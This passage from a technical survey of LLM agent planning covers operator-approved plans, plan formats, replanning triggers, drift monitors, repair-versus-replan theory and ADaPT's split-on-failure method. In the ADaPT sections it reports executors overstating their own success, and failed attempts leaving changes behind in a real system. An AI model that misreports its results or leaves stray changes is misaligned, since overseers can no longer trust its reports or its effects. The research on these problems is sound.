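*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a planning system used in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. The system first condenses the user's conversation into a defined task. It then assesses each available tool separately for relevance, so the planner reads only the descriptions it needs. The planner writes a complete plan that specifies the inputs and outputs of every step. If plan review is switched on, the system pauses before execution so operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

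In one example, a user wants to know whether the beam's size depends on the gap between certain magnets. The user asks Osprey to look up the smallest and largest gaps of the past three days, then write a script that moves the magnets across that range and back while measuring the beam. Osprey plans to find the right control variables among more than 10,000 channels, retrieve their history, calculate the range, write and run the script, and plot the results. An expert would typically need a couple of hours to prepare such a measurement.

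When the operators review this plan, neither the range nor the script exists yet, so they can judge the planned steps but not the commands that will move the magnets. Osprey therefore adds a second approval during the run. It shows the operators the generated code before executing it and requires their explicit consent for every step that controls the machine. It can also retry a failed step a limited number of times or write a new plan, so the plan is not strictly fixed. Hellert and colleagues ran the measurement successfully on the real accelerator, which shows that the arrangement is workable, but the demonstration did not measure how often operators notice a bad plan.

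### How the form of a plan affects web agents

In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of expressing the same plan in a framework called PlanAhead. They used WebArena, a set of tasks on self-contained test websites such as an online shop and a map service. To find tasks that might benefit from planning, they first ran an agent without a planner on 381 tasks, five times with each of five models. The agent failed all 25 attempts on 158 tasks, which became the test set.

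For each of these tasks, the planner saw the goal and a single screenshot of the starting page. It wrote one plan, which never changed, and the executor could then take up to 30 actions. Three models served as planner and executor in all nine possible combinations, with five runs per task for each form of plan. The four forms were:

- a numbered list of subgoals
- a checklist of conditions to meet, in no particular order
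- pseudocode, which resembles a computer program with loops and "if" statements
- a narrative paragraph describing what to do

Zambrano and colleagues split the success rate into two parts: the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in five runs, and the share of runs that succeeded on those tasks. Averaging their results over the nine combinations gives these figures:

| Form of plan | Tasks solved at least once | Successful runs on those tasks | Successful runs on all tasks |
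|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | 6.0% | 47% | 2.7% |
| Checklist | 6.0% | 46% | 2.8% |
| Pseudocode | 5.1% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Narrative | 6.3% | 56% | 3.5% |

The form of the plan made little difference to how many tasks the agents could solve at least once, but agents with narrative plans repeated their successes more often. These effects are small, given that one task accounts for about 0.6 percentage points in the first column and the success rates of individual combinations have standard errors of 0.4 to 0.8 points.

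The best plan format also depended on the models. When Qwen 2.5-VL executed the plans, it solved the most tasks at least once with checklists, whichever model wrote them. Across all combinations, the highest share of tasks solved at least once was 10.7%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash followed numbered lists written by GPT-4.1 mini. The highest share of successful runs was 5.6%, when Gemini both wrote and executed narrative plans. These 2025 models are well behind current ones, so the rankings may not carry over.

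Agents using the study's planning methods, including a baseline that replanned at every step, collectively solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once. Zambrano and colleagues attribute this to planning, since the agent without a planner had solved none of them. But some of these successes may be luck, because each task received 195 attempts with a plan and only 25 without one, and the number of unsolved tasks was still falling as attempts without a plan increased.

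A supervisor reading these plans would also see few of the actual actions and no planned checkpoints, because the planners were told to keep the numbered lists high-level and all of them were told to leave out steps that only verify earlier work. But more detail can cause failures. On tasks that were already easy, some executors failed because they searched for the exact words or page sections named in the plan when a looser search would have worked. A checklist constrains the executor least because it leaves the order of the work open, and the order was what made the plan harmful in the restaurant-booking example.

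## Agents that rewrite the remaining plan

An agent with adaptive replanning can change the remaining steps of its plan as it works. This raises the success rate in most experiments. However, a new plan can also cause a run to fail when the old one would have succeeded, so the results depend on when the agent reconsiders its plan and how much of the plan it changes.

### The replanning loop

The loop uses the same planner and executor as a plan-then-execute agent and adds a review between steps:

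```
plan = planner(task)
history = []
while plan has steps left:
    step = first step of plan
    result = executor(step)
    move step from plan to history, with its result
    if trigger(history, plan):
        verdict = review(task, history, plan)
        if verdict is "keep":     leave plan unchanged
        if verdict is "repair":   change the steps that no longer hold
        if verdict is "replace":  plan = planner(task, history)
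```

In the duplicate-invoice example, the first of the five billing steps finds no order with two invoices. If the review keeps the plan, the agent next looks for code in the wrong service. A repair might keep the general sequence (find the code, fix it, test it, release it) and point it at another service, though the agent would still be guessing which one. A replacement would start again from the task and the search result, perhaps by comparing the two copies of one invoice. The planner needs the history to write a replacement, or the new plan may repeat work the agent has already done.

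When a language model replans, repairing a plan and replacing it can be hard to tell apart. The planner in *PLAN-AND-ACT* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) writes a complete new plan after every action, but it first reads the earlier plans and actions, so it can copy whatever still applies.

### When to review the plan

The trigger determines how often the review takes place and what can set it off.

| Trigger | When the review happens | Main weakness |
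|---|---|---|
| Every step | After each result | Many model calls, and many chances to spoil a good plan |
| Failure | When a step fails its check | Overlooks steps that succeed but show that the plan is wrong |
| Monitor's signal | When a rule detects a pattern, such as a repeated action | Overlooks problems that no rule describes |

The empty search in the invoice example is not an error, because the database processed the query correctly. An agent that reviews its plan only when a tool fails would continue unless the step had its own success criterion, such as finding at least one order with two invoices. A monitor for repeated actions wouldn't be triggered either, since the agent hasn't repeated anything yet. Reviewing the plan after every step ensures that the planner gets the result while the plan can still change, although it may misinterpret that result.

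Frequent reviews can use a lot of computation. If the planner rewrites all the remaining steps after every step, it writes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 steps for a ten-step plan that never needed to change. It can write less by checking whether the plan still holds and writing a new one only if it doesn't.

### Gains on web tasks

Erdogan and colleagues used WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on test websites, to test replanning after every action. Their planner writes high-level steps, and their executor turns them into clicks and typing. For example, if the task is to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the first plan can't include the contributor's name. Once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the planner writes a new plan that includes it. The plan therefore also stores facts the agent will need later.

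Both roles used versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the success rates for different amounts of training.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Executor trained on benchmark data | Executor with additional synthetic training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 36.36% | 36.97% |
| Untrained, fixed plan | 14.21% | 17.16% | 23.63% |
| Trained, fixed plan | 29.63% | 42.42% | 43.63% |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.24% | 48.48% | 53.94% |

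With the best executor, replanning added 10.31 percentage points, or 17 more solved tasks. When both models also wrote out their reasoning before each plan and action, success reached 57.58%. The agent with a fixed plan did well at tasks such as opening a particular page, sorting a table or posting a comment. It struggled when it had to interpret content that appeared only during the run, such as search results or a list of transactions, which is where early observations should help most.

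Some of the gain may come from extra training rather than replanning. The replanning planner received extra training on examples of revised plans, and the comparison doesn't include a fixed planner with the same amount of extra training. The table also shows that poor plans can hurt performance. The best-trained executor solved 36.97% of the tasks without a planner, but only 23.63% when it followed plans from an untrained planner. Replanning more often would hardly help an agent with such a poor planner.

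The agent in *WEBDART* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) checks its plan at every step but rewrites it only if it has found something useful. It divides each task into navigating the website, extracting information, and analysing or acting on that information. The initial navigation plan is deliberately cautious. For example, the agent may plan to visit every page in a product category and leave the filtering for later. If it then finds a price filter or a sort button, it can change the navigation plan to use it.

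They tested this with GPT-4o on WebChoreArena, which sets longer chores on the WebArena websites. On shopping tasks, replanning cut the average number of navigation steps from 32.9 to 18.2 and raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.5%. The effect was much smaller on the other three sites, where accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.7 points. On the site for managing a shop, the agent took one more step on average. Yang and colleagues explain that tasks there are impossible without filters and sorting, so the agent presumably had few shortcuts left to discover.

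The step counts also exclude the work of checking the plan. If each check takes a separate model call, 18.2 steps require about 36 calls, slightly more than the 32.9 needed without checks. The revised plans were better, but producing them may not have taken less computation.

One of the tasks shows why replanning only when a step fails isn't always enough. The agent had to count a user's posts in each forum and planned to go through all the forums in alphabetical order. It then noticed that the user's profile page linked to a list of their posts, and switched to using that list. It could have followed the original plan for a very long time without any step failing.

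### How revised plans differ from human ones

An agent that replans only after a failure already knows that part of its plan didn't work. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, studied such an agent on 104 tasks on live websites, mainly with the small model GPT-5 nano. After the agent had worked on a subgoal, a language model judged whether it had succeeded. If the agent still failed after several attempts, it could replan once. If it judged the old plan salvageable, it wrote the next subgoals from its current position. Otherwise, it wrote a new plan from scratch.

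Replanning raised the share of subgoals completed and the overall success rate. Some of this improvement may come from the extra attempt rather than the new plan, since the comparison doesn't separate the two.

Aghzal and colleagues also compared the agent's plans with reference plans based on human experts' annotations. The agent wrote some plans in plain English and others in PDDL, a formal planning language that specifies each action's conditions and effects. After replanning, exact matches for the human-written steps fell from 60.6% to 56.1% in the English plans and from 67.7% to 59.0% in the PDDL plans.

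Exploring the website seems to have made the formal planner leave out steps and the plain-language planner add them. In the formal plans, the share of human steps that were missing altogether rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. That share barely changed in the plain-language plans, but the share of the agent's steps with no human counterpart rose from 29.4% to 35.0%.

These percentages count individual steps, so they don't measure the share of plans that were wrong. A step can differ from the human version and still work. The rise in missing steps may be partly a result of the procedure, because an agent continuing an old plan has little reason to list subgoals it has already completed. Even so, the revised plans worked better but looked less like what a person would have written, which could make them harder to review.

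Better plans also have limited value if the executor can't carry them out. Even with the human plans, the agent completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of cases. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page, and it often repeated actions that had already failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst of the three tested models at executing plans, gained very little from replanning.

### When a new plan does harm

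A planner that reviews a run can flag problems that don't exist. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied the damage this causes. They compared several ways for a stronger model to help a basic agent with the Python issues in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems. The basic agent follows the same standard plan as in *From Plan to Action*, from finding the relevant code to validating the patch.

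One of these methods, SAGE, replans only after a run has finished, not during it. A stronger model reads the record of the run, without knowing whether the agent succeeded, and writes a new plan for the whole task. The agent then starts over with this plan.

LivePlan works during the run and leaves the standard plan in place. Ordinary code assigns each action to a phase of the plan and checks for ten kinds of "behavioral drift". If the agent is about to patch code before locating the bug, submit its work without validating it, or continue in a loop, the code blocks the action. After five blocks in a row, it lets the agent proceed. Less serious signs, such as more than seven consecutive steps in the same phase, only trigger advice, because a hard bug may need a long search.

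The advice concerns only the next step. LivePlan can use a standard message, such as a suggestion to focus on the relevant code or start writing the fix. If at least five steps have passed since it last consulted the stronger model, it requests more specific advice from that model. The rules detect problems, so the advisor doesn't have to.

The table gives the share of issues solved with each method. "Regular advice" means that the stronger model reviewed the run every five steps, whether or not a rule had detected a problem.

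| Model running the agent | No help | SAGE | Regular advice | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 18.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 50.4% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

LivePlan improved results by 5 to 15 points, while SAGE lowered them for two of the three models. In one case, SAGE's plan referred to a file that wasn't in the repository. The agent had solved the issue without help, but with this plan it spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never produced a patch. Liu and colleagues observed that weaker models tend to follow detailed instructions even when the instructions are wrong. A specific plan from a stronger model can therefore do more damage than a vague one.

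The comparison with regular advice is more informative, because both methods used the same advisor. Across the three models, regular advice helped the agent solve 99 issues that it had failed to solve alone, compared with 92 for LivePlan. But regular advice also made the agent fail on 44 issues that it had solved alone, compared with 11 for LivePlan. LivePlan did better mainly because it disrupted fewer successful runs. It still consulted the advisor at least once in 83% to 94% of runs, so this advantage came more from better timing than from leaving the agent without advice.

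The timing of advice affected the outcome of a run in which the advisor checked the agent every five steps. At step 10, the agent had just opened the code that contained the bug, but the advisor concluded that it hadn't found the bug yet and told it to keep exploring. By the time the advisor suggested a patch, after step 15, the agent had already decided to finish. A next-step suggestion can also be wrong, but it commits the agent to less than a complete plan does.

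Chance accounts for some of these differences, since the same agent may solve an issue in one run and fail in the next. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only issues that the unaided agent either solved twice or failed twice. LivePlan's gains fell to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points, about 60% of their original size, and SAGE still lowered success for the same two models. The smaller figures may understate the benefit, because this restriction removes borderline issues, where advice probably helps most.

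LivePlan's rules check whether the agent follows a sound procedure, not whether it is working on the right problem. An agent that searched, patched and tested the billing service in the correct order would break none of the main rules, even if the fault were in the mail service.

### Training a model to choose the moment

Developers can also train a model to decide for itself when to make a new plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, start from a comparison of costs and benefits. Let *c* be everything the agent currently knows, *p* its old plan and *p′* a possible new one. If V is the expected future reward, the advantage of planning is

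A = E[V(c, p′)] − V(c, p)

E averages over the plans the model might write. The agent should plan only if A is greater than the cost of planning, which includes generating the text, the delay, and the instability from changing course too often. Similarly, an agent should make an observation only if it costs less than R − F. Unlike R − F, A can be negative, because the new plan may be worse than the old one.

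Their first experiments tested Llama 3.3 70B in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a simulated search through a network where the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. The model planned at fixed frequencies, from every step to never, and did best at an intermediate frequency in both environments. In the network search, it backtracked most when it planned at every step, which suggests that it kept changing its destination.

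When Paglieri and colleagues told a model to plan only when necessary, it often ended up always planning or never planning. Newer models may follow such an instruction better.

They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter games in which the larger model had planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded progress in the game and penalized the length of its plans. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning produced a planning agent that did worse than one trained never to plan. With both stages, the small model scored 0.387, slightly more than the untrained larger model's 0.379, and generated 85% less text.

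The second stage also made the agent better at dropping plans that no longer suited the situation. A language model that judged the runs rated 41% of the agent's plans as appropriately replaced, up from 35% after imitation alone. The share of plans the agent completed rose from 16% to 20%. These are modest changes, and results from a game that waits for each move provide little evidence about tasks where delays matter.

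When the penalty for planning was raised, the agent wrote fewer and shorter plans and performed almost as well. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that it had begun to do some of the planning internally. The agent then generates less text, but part of its plan is no longer written down. The trained agent could also follow plans written by a person. With human plans it collected diamonds and completed the game, which it never did on its own.

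### Repair or a fresh plan

An agent that decides to change its plan must also decide how much of it to keep. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared plan repair with replanning from scratch, and measured the difference between the old and new plans. If Π is the set of actions in the old plan and Π′ the set in the new one, the distance between them is

D(Π, Π′) = |Π \ Π′| + |Π′ \ Π|

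This is the number of actions removed plus the number added. A smaller distance means a more stable plan.

Suppose the agent in the invoice example replaces its four remaining billing steps with these: read the mail service's log, attach an identifier to each message, test the change with a late confirmation, and release the change and watch for new duplicates. It has removed three steps and added three, so the distance is 6. The last step counts as unchanged because its wording is the same in both plans. But it now releases a different change to a different service, which is probably what a supervisor would most want to know. With plain-language plans, the measure's accuracy depends on how the steps are worded. A formal plan would avoid this problem by naming the service in the action.

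*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) describes tests with classical planning programs in which repair was faster than replanning and made fewer revisions. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, reports that in one set of problems repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while replanning changed 66.0%.

More recently, *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results for travel-planning agents. The researchers took itineraries that a traveller had already accepted and disrupted them with cancelled flights, unavailable hotels and closed attractions. They tested 500 cases with a single disruption and 200 with several at once. For single disruptions, a method that repairs a hierarchical plan nearly matched full replanning in overall success and kept considerably more of the itinerary.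 According to Tewari's summary of the figures, repair methods preserved 86% to 92% of an itinerary's content, compared with 57% to 65% for replanning. Full replanning beat hierarchical repair only when there were several disruptions and the strongest model wrote the new plan.

A revised plan can be similar to the old one and still break commitments to other agents. Talamadupula and colleagues distinguish three goals for replanning: finding a workable plan quickly, staying close to the old plan, and delivering the results that other agents are counting on. They compared these goals by using the same planning program to pursue each one on 48 simulated warehouse problems in which packages fell off their carriers and vehicles broke down.

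Starting afresh was orders of magnitude faster than pursuing the other two goals, where the program seems to have spent most of its time optimising similarity or commitments. Aiming for similarity preserved the most actions, as expected, but it also generally broke the most commitments, such as a promise to deliver a package to a particular packing station. A preserved action may no longer have its original effect once circumstances have changed, and the few actions that change may be the ones others were relying on.

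The company with the duplicate invoices may have promised customers that Friday's invoices will arrive on time. A revised plan that pauses the mail service on Thursday could break that promise even if it keeps nearly every step of the old plan. A limit on the number of changed steps may not prevent this, so developers should state such promises as separate requirements.

### A threshold for repair

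Tewari derives a rule for choosing between repair and replanning from the extent of the damage. Suppose a plan has *n* actions left and a disruption makes some of them impossible. The agent then has to recheck those actions and every action that depends on them. Let *d* be the share of the remaining plan that this affects, from 0 to 1. The values of repairing the plan, replacing it and abandoning the task are

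U_repair(d) = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ n δ_R(d)

U_replan = V − c_P − σ n δ_P

U_abandon = W

V is the value of the best plan still possible, and W is the value of giving up or handing the task to a person. Δ(d) is the quality lost by using a repaired plan instead of the best new one. The cost of producing the plan is c_R(d) for repair and c_P for replanning. The number of changed actions, measured by Fox and colleagues' distance, is n δ_R(d) for repair and n δ_P for replanning. σ is the "stability price", the burden each changed action places on people and other agents who rely on the plan.

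The theory assumes that repair costs, quality losses and the number of changes all start at zero and rise steadily with the damage. It also assumes that repair never changes more of the plan than replanning does, and that when the whole plan is affected, repair is no better than replanning before counting the penalty for changing the plan. Under these assumptions, the better choice switches at no more than one threshold, *d\**. The agent should repair the plan if the damage is below the threshold and replace it if above, provided that a new plan is worth more than abandoning the task. If the penalty is high enough, repair is better than replanning at any level of damage.

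Tewari's standard example has 30 remaining actions, with V = 40, c_P = 3 and δ_P = 0.8. For repair, c_R(d) = 6d^1.2, Δ(d) = 8d^1.5 and δ_R(d) = 0.25d. If the damage affects half the plan, so that d = 0.5, the values work out as follows:

| | Repair | Replan |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best possible plan | 40 | 40 |
| Loss of quality | 2.83 | 0 |
| Cost of producing the plan | 2.61 | 3 |
| **Value if σ = 0** | **34.56** | **37** |
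| Number of changes | 3.75 | 24 |
| Cost of the changes if σ = 0.25 | 0.94 | 6 |
| **Value if σ = 0.25** | **33.62** | **31** |

If changes carry no penalty, the agent should write a new plan. With a penalty of 0.25 per change, it should repair the old one, even though the repaired plan is worse. For this amount of damage, the choice switches at a penalty of about 0.12. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.25 moves the threshold *d\** from about 0.32 to about 0.65, so the agent would repair a plan with up to roughly twice as much damage.

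The plan's structure also matters because it determines how many actions a failure affects. In a chain of 30 actions where each depends on the one before, a randomly chosen failure affects 15.5 actions on average, or 52% of the plan. If the same actions form three independent chains of ten, it affects 5.5, or 18%. With no penalty for changing the plan, the average failure calls for a new plan in the first case and a repair in the second. These figures are upper limits, since an agent can sometimes replace a failed action with another that has the same effect and leave the rest of the plan unchanged.

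Working out how badly a disruption has damaged the plan also takes effort, and it is worthwhile only if the result could change whether the agent replans. If disruptions nearly always justify a new plan, the agent can skip this step and replan every time.

In Tewari's extended model, which covers repeated disruptions, each repair makes the plan slightly less efficient to run, an effect he calls "patch debt". If this debt can grow large enough, the agent should eventually stop repairing the plan and write a new one. This conclusion assumes that every repair adds to the debt, but a repair that simplifies the plan would reduce it.

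Language models produce new plans easily. The theory implies that as c_P approaches zero, an agent with no penalty for changing its plan should replan after almost every disturbance, however small. Such an agent has no reason to consider the people who approved the old plan, so Tewari recommends that developers add an explicit penalty for each change.

Setting that charge would be difficult in practice. Tewari didn't estimate any of the quantities from real agents, and his numerical tests check the mathematics, not how well the model describes actual planning. Developers can log the cost of producing plans and count the changes, but to measure the loss of quality they would have to try both repair and replanning on the same disruption. The stability price is a policy decision, and a single price per action gives a corrected search term the same weight as a release to a different service.

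The definition of damage also leaves out plans whose steps can still be carried out but no longer serve the goal. After the empty search in the billing database, the agent can still carry out all four remaining steps, so *d* is zero and the formula favours keeping a plan that can't stop the duplicate invoices. To apply the formula correctly, the agent would first have to realise that the fault probably lies elsewhere, and then count those steps as broken.

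## Splitting a subtask only after it fails

A decompose-on-failure agent splits a task only after an attempt at it fails, so it writes no plan for work it can already do and plans in detail only where the work turns out to be hard. ADaPT, an early example by Prasad and colleagues, did far better than fixed plans with 2023 models. With newer models, it has had trouble beating an agent with no written plan, and later systems use other rules to decide when to split a task.

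### How ADaPT works

ADaPT has an executor, a planner and a controller, which is ordinary code that connects the two:

```
adapt(task, level):
    if level > maximum level: return failure
    if executor(task) reports success: return success
    subtasks, logic = planner(task)
    results = adapt(subtask, level + 1) for each subtask
    return logic(results)
```

The executor is a ReAct agent with a limited number of actions per attempt, between 15 and 20 in the experiments. Its instructions include examples of basic skills, such as heating an object in a microwave. They also tell it to output "task completed" when it judges that it has succeeded and "task failed" when it can't proceed. If the attempt doesn't succeed, the controller calls the planner, which usually writes three to five subtasks. The controller treats each subtask as a new task, so the executor tries it whole, and the planner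 splits it further only if that attempt doesn't succeed.

The planner also joins the subtasks with AND or OR. Subtasks joined by AND must all succeed, in order. Subtasks joined by OR are alternatives, and the agent stops at the first one that works. For example, to put a clean mug on a desk, the agent has to find a mug AND clean it AND put it on the desk. If the agent can't find a mug, the planner might split that subtask into looking on the countertop OR in the cabinet OR in the drawer. Prasad and colleagues kept the plans short because a ten-step plan written before the agent knows where the mug is would depend on guesses, and one wrong guess could spoil the later steps.

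Unlike an agent that rewrites a flat list of steps, ADaPT never changes a subtask it has already written and can only add smaller subtasks under it. The planner writes the lower levels of the tree later than the upper ones, so observations can still influence them, but only if the controller passes those observations on. In the household experiments, the controller passed on the last successful action. In the shopping experiments, it passed on the current web page and a list of failed subtasks, without the reasons they failed.

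### The invoice repair, split on failure

In the duplicate-invoice example, ADaPT would first give the executor the whole task. Suppose the executor searches the billing database, reads some of the billing code, finds nothing wrong and outputs "task failed". The planner then writes three subtasks, and the run continues like this:

- Stop the duplicate invoices (failed)
  - Find the cause (failed)
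    - Look for a fault in the billing service (failed)
    - OR look for a fault in the mail service (succeeded)
    - OR look for a fault in the order service (not needed)
  - AND repair the cause (succeeded)
  - AND check that the duplicates have stopped (succeeded)

The agent makes six attempts and calls the planner twice. It never splits the repair, because the executor can complete it in one attempt when given the finding about late confirmations. The controller has to pass on that finding, as it passed on the identifier of a matching product in the shopping experiments. Otherwise, the executor would start the repair with no information about what to fix.

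The result also depends on whether the planner chooses AND or OR. If the planner had joined the three services with AND, the agent would have needed to find a fault in all three, and would have reported failure even after finding the real cause.

Some failures have nothing to do with the size of a subtask. If the agent doesn't have permission to read the mail service's log, every smaller subtask that needs the log will fail for the same reason. ADaPT would keep splitting until it reached the maximum level.

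### What trying first costs

Suppose the planner always writes four subtasks and the tree can have three levels, counting the original task as the first. In the worst case, the executor makes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 attempts and the planner writes 1 + 4 = 5 plans. The agent may still succeed if all 16 of the smallest subtasks work. A fixed plan listing the same 16 subtasks from the start would need one planner call and 16 attempts, so discovering where to split takes five failed attempts and four extra plans.

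The maximum number of attempts rises quickly with depth. With *b* subtasks per split and *d* levels, it is (bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1), or 85 for four subtasks and four levels. The published algorithm also calls the planner after a failure at the lowest level, even though the agent can't carry out the resulting subtasks. This could add as many as 16 useless planner calls in the three-level example, but a simple check in the controller would prevent them.

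In the best case, the executor completes the whole task at the first attempt and the planner does nothing. Trying first therefore makes sense if this is likely enough. Let *p* be the probability that the first attempt succeeds, *c* its cost, and *S* the cost of planning the subtasks and carrying them out. Trying first costs c + (1 − p)S on average, so it is cheaper than splitting at once if

p > c/S

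If making a plan takes as much effort as one attempt and the task needs four subtasks, S is 5c and the first attempt needs only a 20% chance of success. This assumes that a failed attempt wastes effort but does no damage.

### Results with GPT-3.5

Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT with versions of GPT-3.5 in three simulated environments. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, WebShop is an online shop with over a million products, and TextCraft, which they created, involves making items from Minecraft. A TextCraft item often requires ingredients that the agent must make first, so its tasks form trees of subtasks.

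The table compares ADaPT with a ReAct agent, a fixed plan, repeated attempts at the whole task, and Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes notes on what went wrong before starting the whole task again. It shows the percentage of test tasks each method completed.

| Method | ALFWorld (134 tasks) | WebShop (100 tasks) | TextCraft (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Fixed plan | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
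| Repeated attempts | 47.8 | 30 | 15 |
| Reflexion | 57.5 | 35 | 32 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

ADaPT beat the fixed plan by 28.3 points on ALFWorld, 27 on WebShop and 25 on TextCraft. The fixed plans were more detailed than ADaPT's and could contain alternatives, such as looking on the countertop or in the cabinet, which made them simple contingent plans. But they had no way to continue when the executor couldn't complete a step.

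Some of ADaPT's gain could come from extra computation. All the methods had comparable budgets, but the ReAct agent and the fixed plan often used fewer model calls because they couldn't recover from failures. Repeated attempts and Reflexion used about as many calls as ADaPT, so they are a fairer comparison. ADaPT beat repeated attempts by 14 to 37 points and Reflexion by 9 to 20. Each result comes from a single run of the test set, and with only 100 shopping tasks, the 9-point lead over Reflexion could be chance. Most of the other differences are too large to be chance.

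Allowing more levels also helped. With a maximum of one level, ADaPT is just the ReAct executor. On a separate set of development tasks, success rose in all three environments when the maximum went from one level to two, and again when it went from two to three. The depth of the tree also matched the difficulty of the task:

| TextCraft recipes | ReAct | ADaPT | Average levels ADaPT used when it succeeded |
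|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels of ingredients | 26.9% | 78.2% | 1.9 |
| Three levels of ingredients | 1.8% | 38.7% | 2.8 |

ADaPT could use up to four levels for both groups, so it wasn't simply splitting as far as the limit allowed. It still failed on most of the harder recipes.

ADaPT's lead over fixed plans was smaller with a better executor, which can handle larger steps and so has less need for a planner to split them. When Prasad and colleagues gave the ALFWorld executor examples tailored to each type of task, the fixed plan's success rate rose to 63.4% and ADaPT's to 79.8%, which cut the gap from 28.3 points to 16.4. An executor given examples of only the most basic skills completed 3.3% of the development tasks alone and 41.7% with ADaPT.

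### ADaPT with newer models

Two later papers tested ADaPT as a baseline for their own systems. *RECAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen where some recipes take more than 50 actions. Every action finishes immediately in the synchronous version of Robotouille, but some take time in the asynchronous version, so an efficient agent chops vegetables while the water boils. *TARED* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna in AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday digital tasks with 457 tools from nine simulated applications.

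| Model and environment | ReAct | ADaPT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ALFWorld | 43.3% | 71.6% | +28.3 |
| GPT-3.5, WebShop | 32% | 44% | +12 |
| GPT-3.5, TextCraft | 19% | 52% | +33 |
| GPT-4o, Robotouille, synchronous | 38% | 40% | +2 |
| GPT-4o, Robotouille, asynchronous | 24% | 14% | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AppWorld | 51.3% | 46.7% | −4.6 |

Better models may not be the only reason ADaPT's advantage disappeared, because the environments also differ and both teams had to adapt it to tasks it wasn't designed for. The asynchronous kitchen is a particularly bad fit. ADaPT finishes one subtask before it starts the next, which makes it hard to chop vegetables while something else is cooking. Zhang and colleagues also note that ADaPT runs each subtask in a separate context, so the model working on one subtask doesn't see most of what happened in the others. A ReAct agent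 sees its whole history, and newer models can use a long history better than GPT-3.5 did.

Each AppWorld run was limited to ten minutes and 100 steps, so failed first attempts used up time that the agent needed later. Mao and colleagues add that ReAct avoids errors in scheduling subtasks and passing results between them. ADaPT still did much better than a fixed plan, which completed 29.3% of the tasks. Its advantage over fixed plans has lasted better than its advantage over agents with no written plan.

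### When failure is a poor signal

ADaPT splits a task only if the executor reports failure, so it relies on that report being accurate. Prasad and colleagues compared the executor's reports with the true results. In ALFWorld and TextCraft, where tasks have clear end states (the agent either has the item or doesn't), the executor overestimated its success rate slightly. In WebShop, where a product can match some of the customer's requirements but not others, it overestimated its success rate by more than 30 points. When the executor wrongly reported success, ADaPT stopped even though further splitting might have helped.

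Such errors accumulate when subtasks depend on each other. Suppose that 10% of the subtasks the executor reports as successful have actually failed, and that these errors are independent. If the executor reports success on all four subtasks in a list joined by AND, the chance that at least one of them has failed is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The controller records all four as complete, so it doesn't call the planner to repair the failure.

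The rule can also miss useful information even when the executor's report is accurate. The empty search of the billing database, for example, counts as a success if the subtask was only to search, and ADaPT moves on to the next billing step. Subtasks therefore need to specify what the agent must achieve, not only what it must do.

A failed attempt can also leave unwanted changes behind. Prasad and colleagues describe no reset between attempts, and the information their controller passes on suggests that each attempt starts where the previous one ended. In TextCraft, for instance, the executor receives the current inventory, including anything that earlier attempts collected. This can save the agent from gathering the same ingredients again. But in the invoice example, the first attempt might add an unnecessary check to the billing service before the executor gives up. The agent would then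 look for the cause in a system it has already changed, and the check might stay there after the real repair.

Damage from failed attempts also changes the calculation of when to try first. If each failed attempt causes damage that costs *h* to undo, trying first is worthwhile only if

p > (c + h)/(S + h)

With S = 5c and no damage, the required chance of success was 20%. If undoing the damage takes as much work as doing the whole split task (h = 5c), it rises to 60%. If the damage can't be undone, as when an agent sends customers a wrong invoice, the required chance approaches 100%.

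WebShop has one such action, buying a product, which ends the task. Prasad and colleagues observed that their executors often bought nothing if earlier subtasks had failed. This lowered ADaPT's score on a measure that gives partial credit for roughly suitable products. A simple program that searched for the customer's request and bought the first result scored 58.3 on this measure, almost as much as ADaPT's 60.0, although it made the right purchase only 24% of the time. For a real customer, buying nothing would usually be better than buying the wrong product.

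The first attempt also takes place before any plan exists. A supervisor who wants to approve the subtasks has nothing to review until the executor has acted and failed, and never sees a plan if it succeeds. Developers could limit the first attempt to read-only tools or run it on a copy of the system. Either measure would remove most of the danger, but an attempt that can't change the real system will almost always fail on a task such as a software release, so it becomes an investigation.

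### Judging a task before trying it

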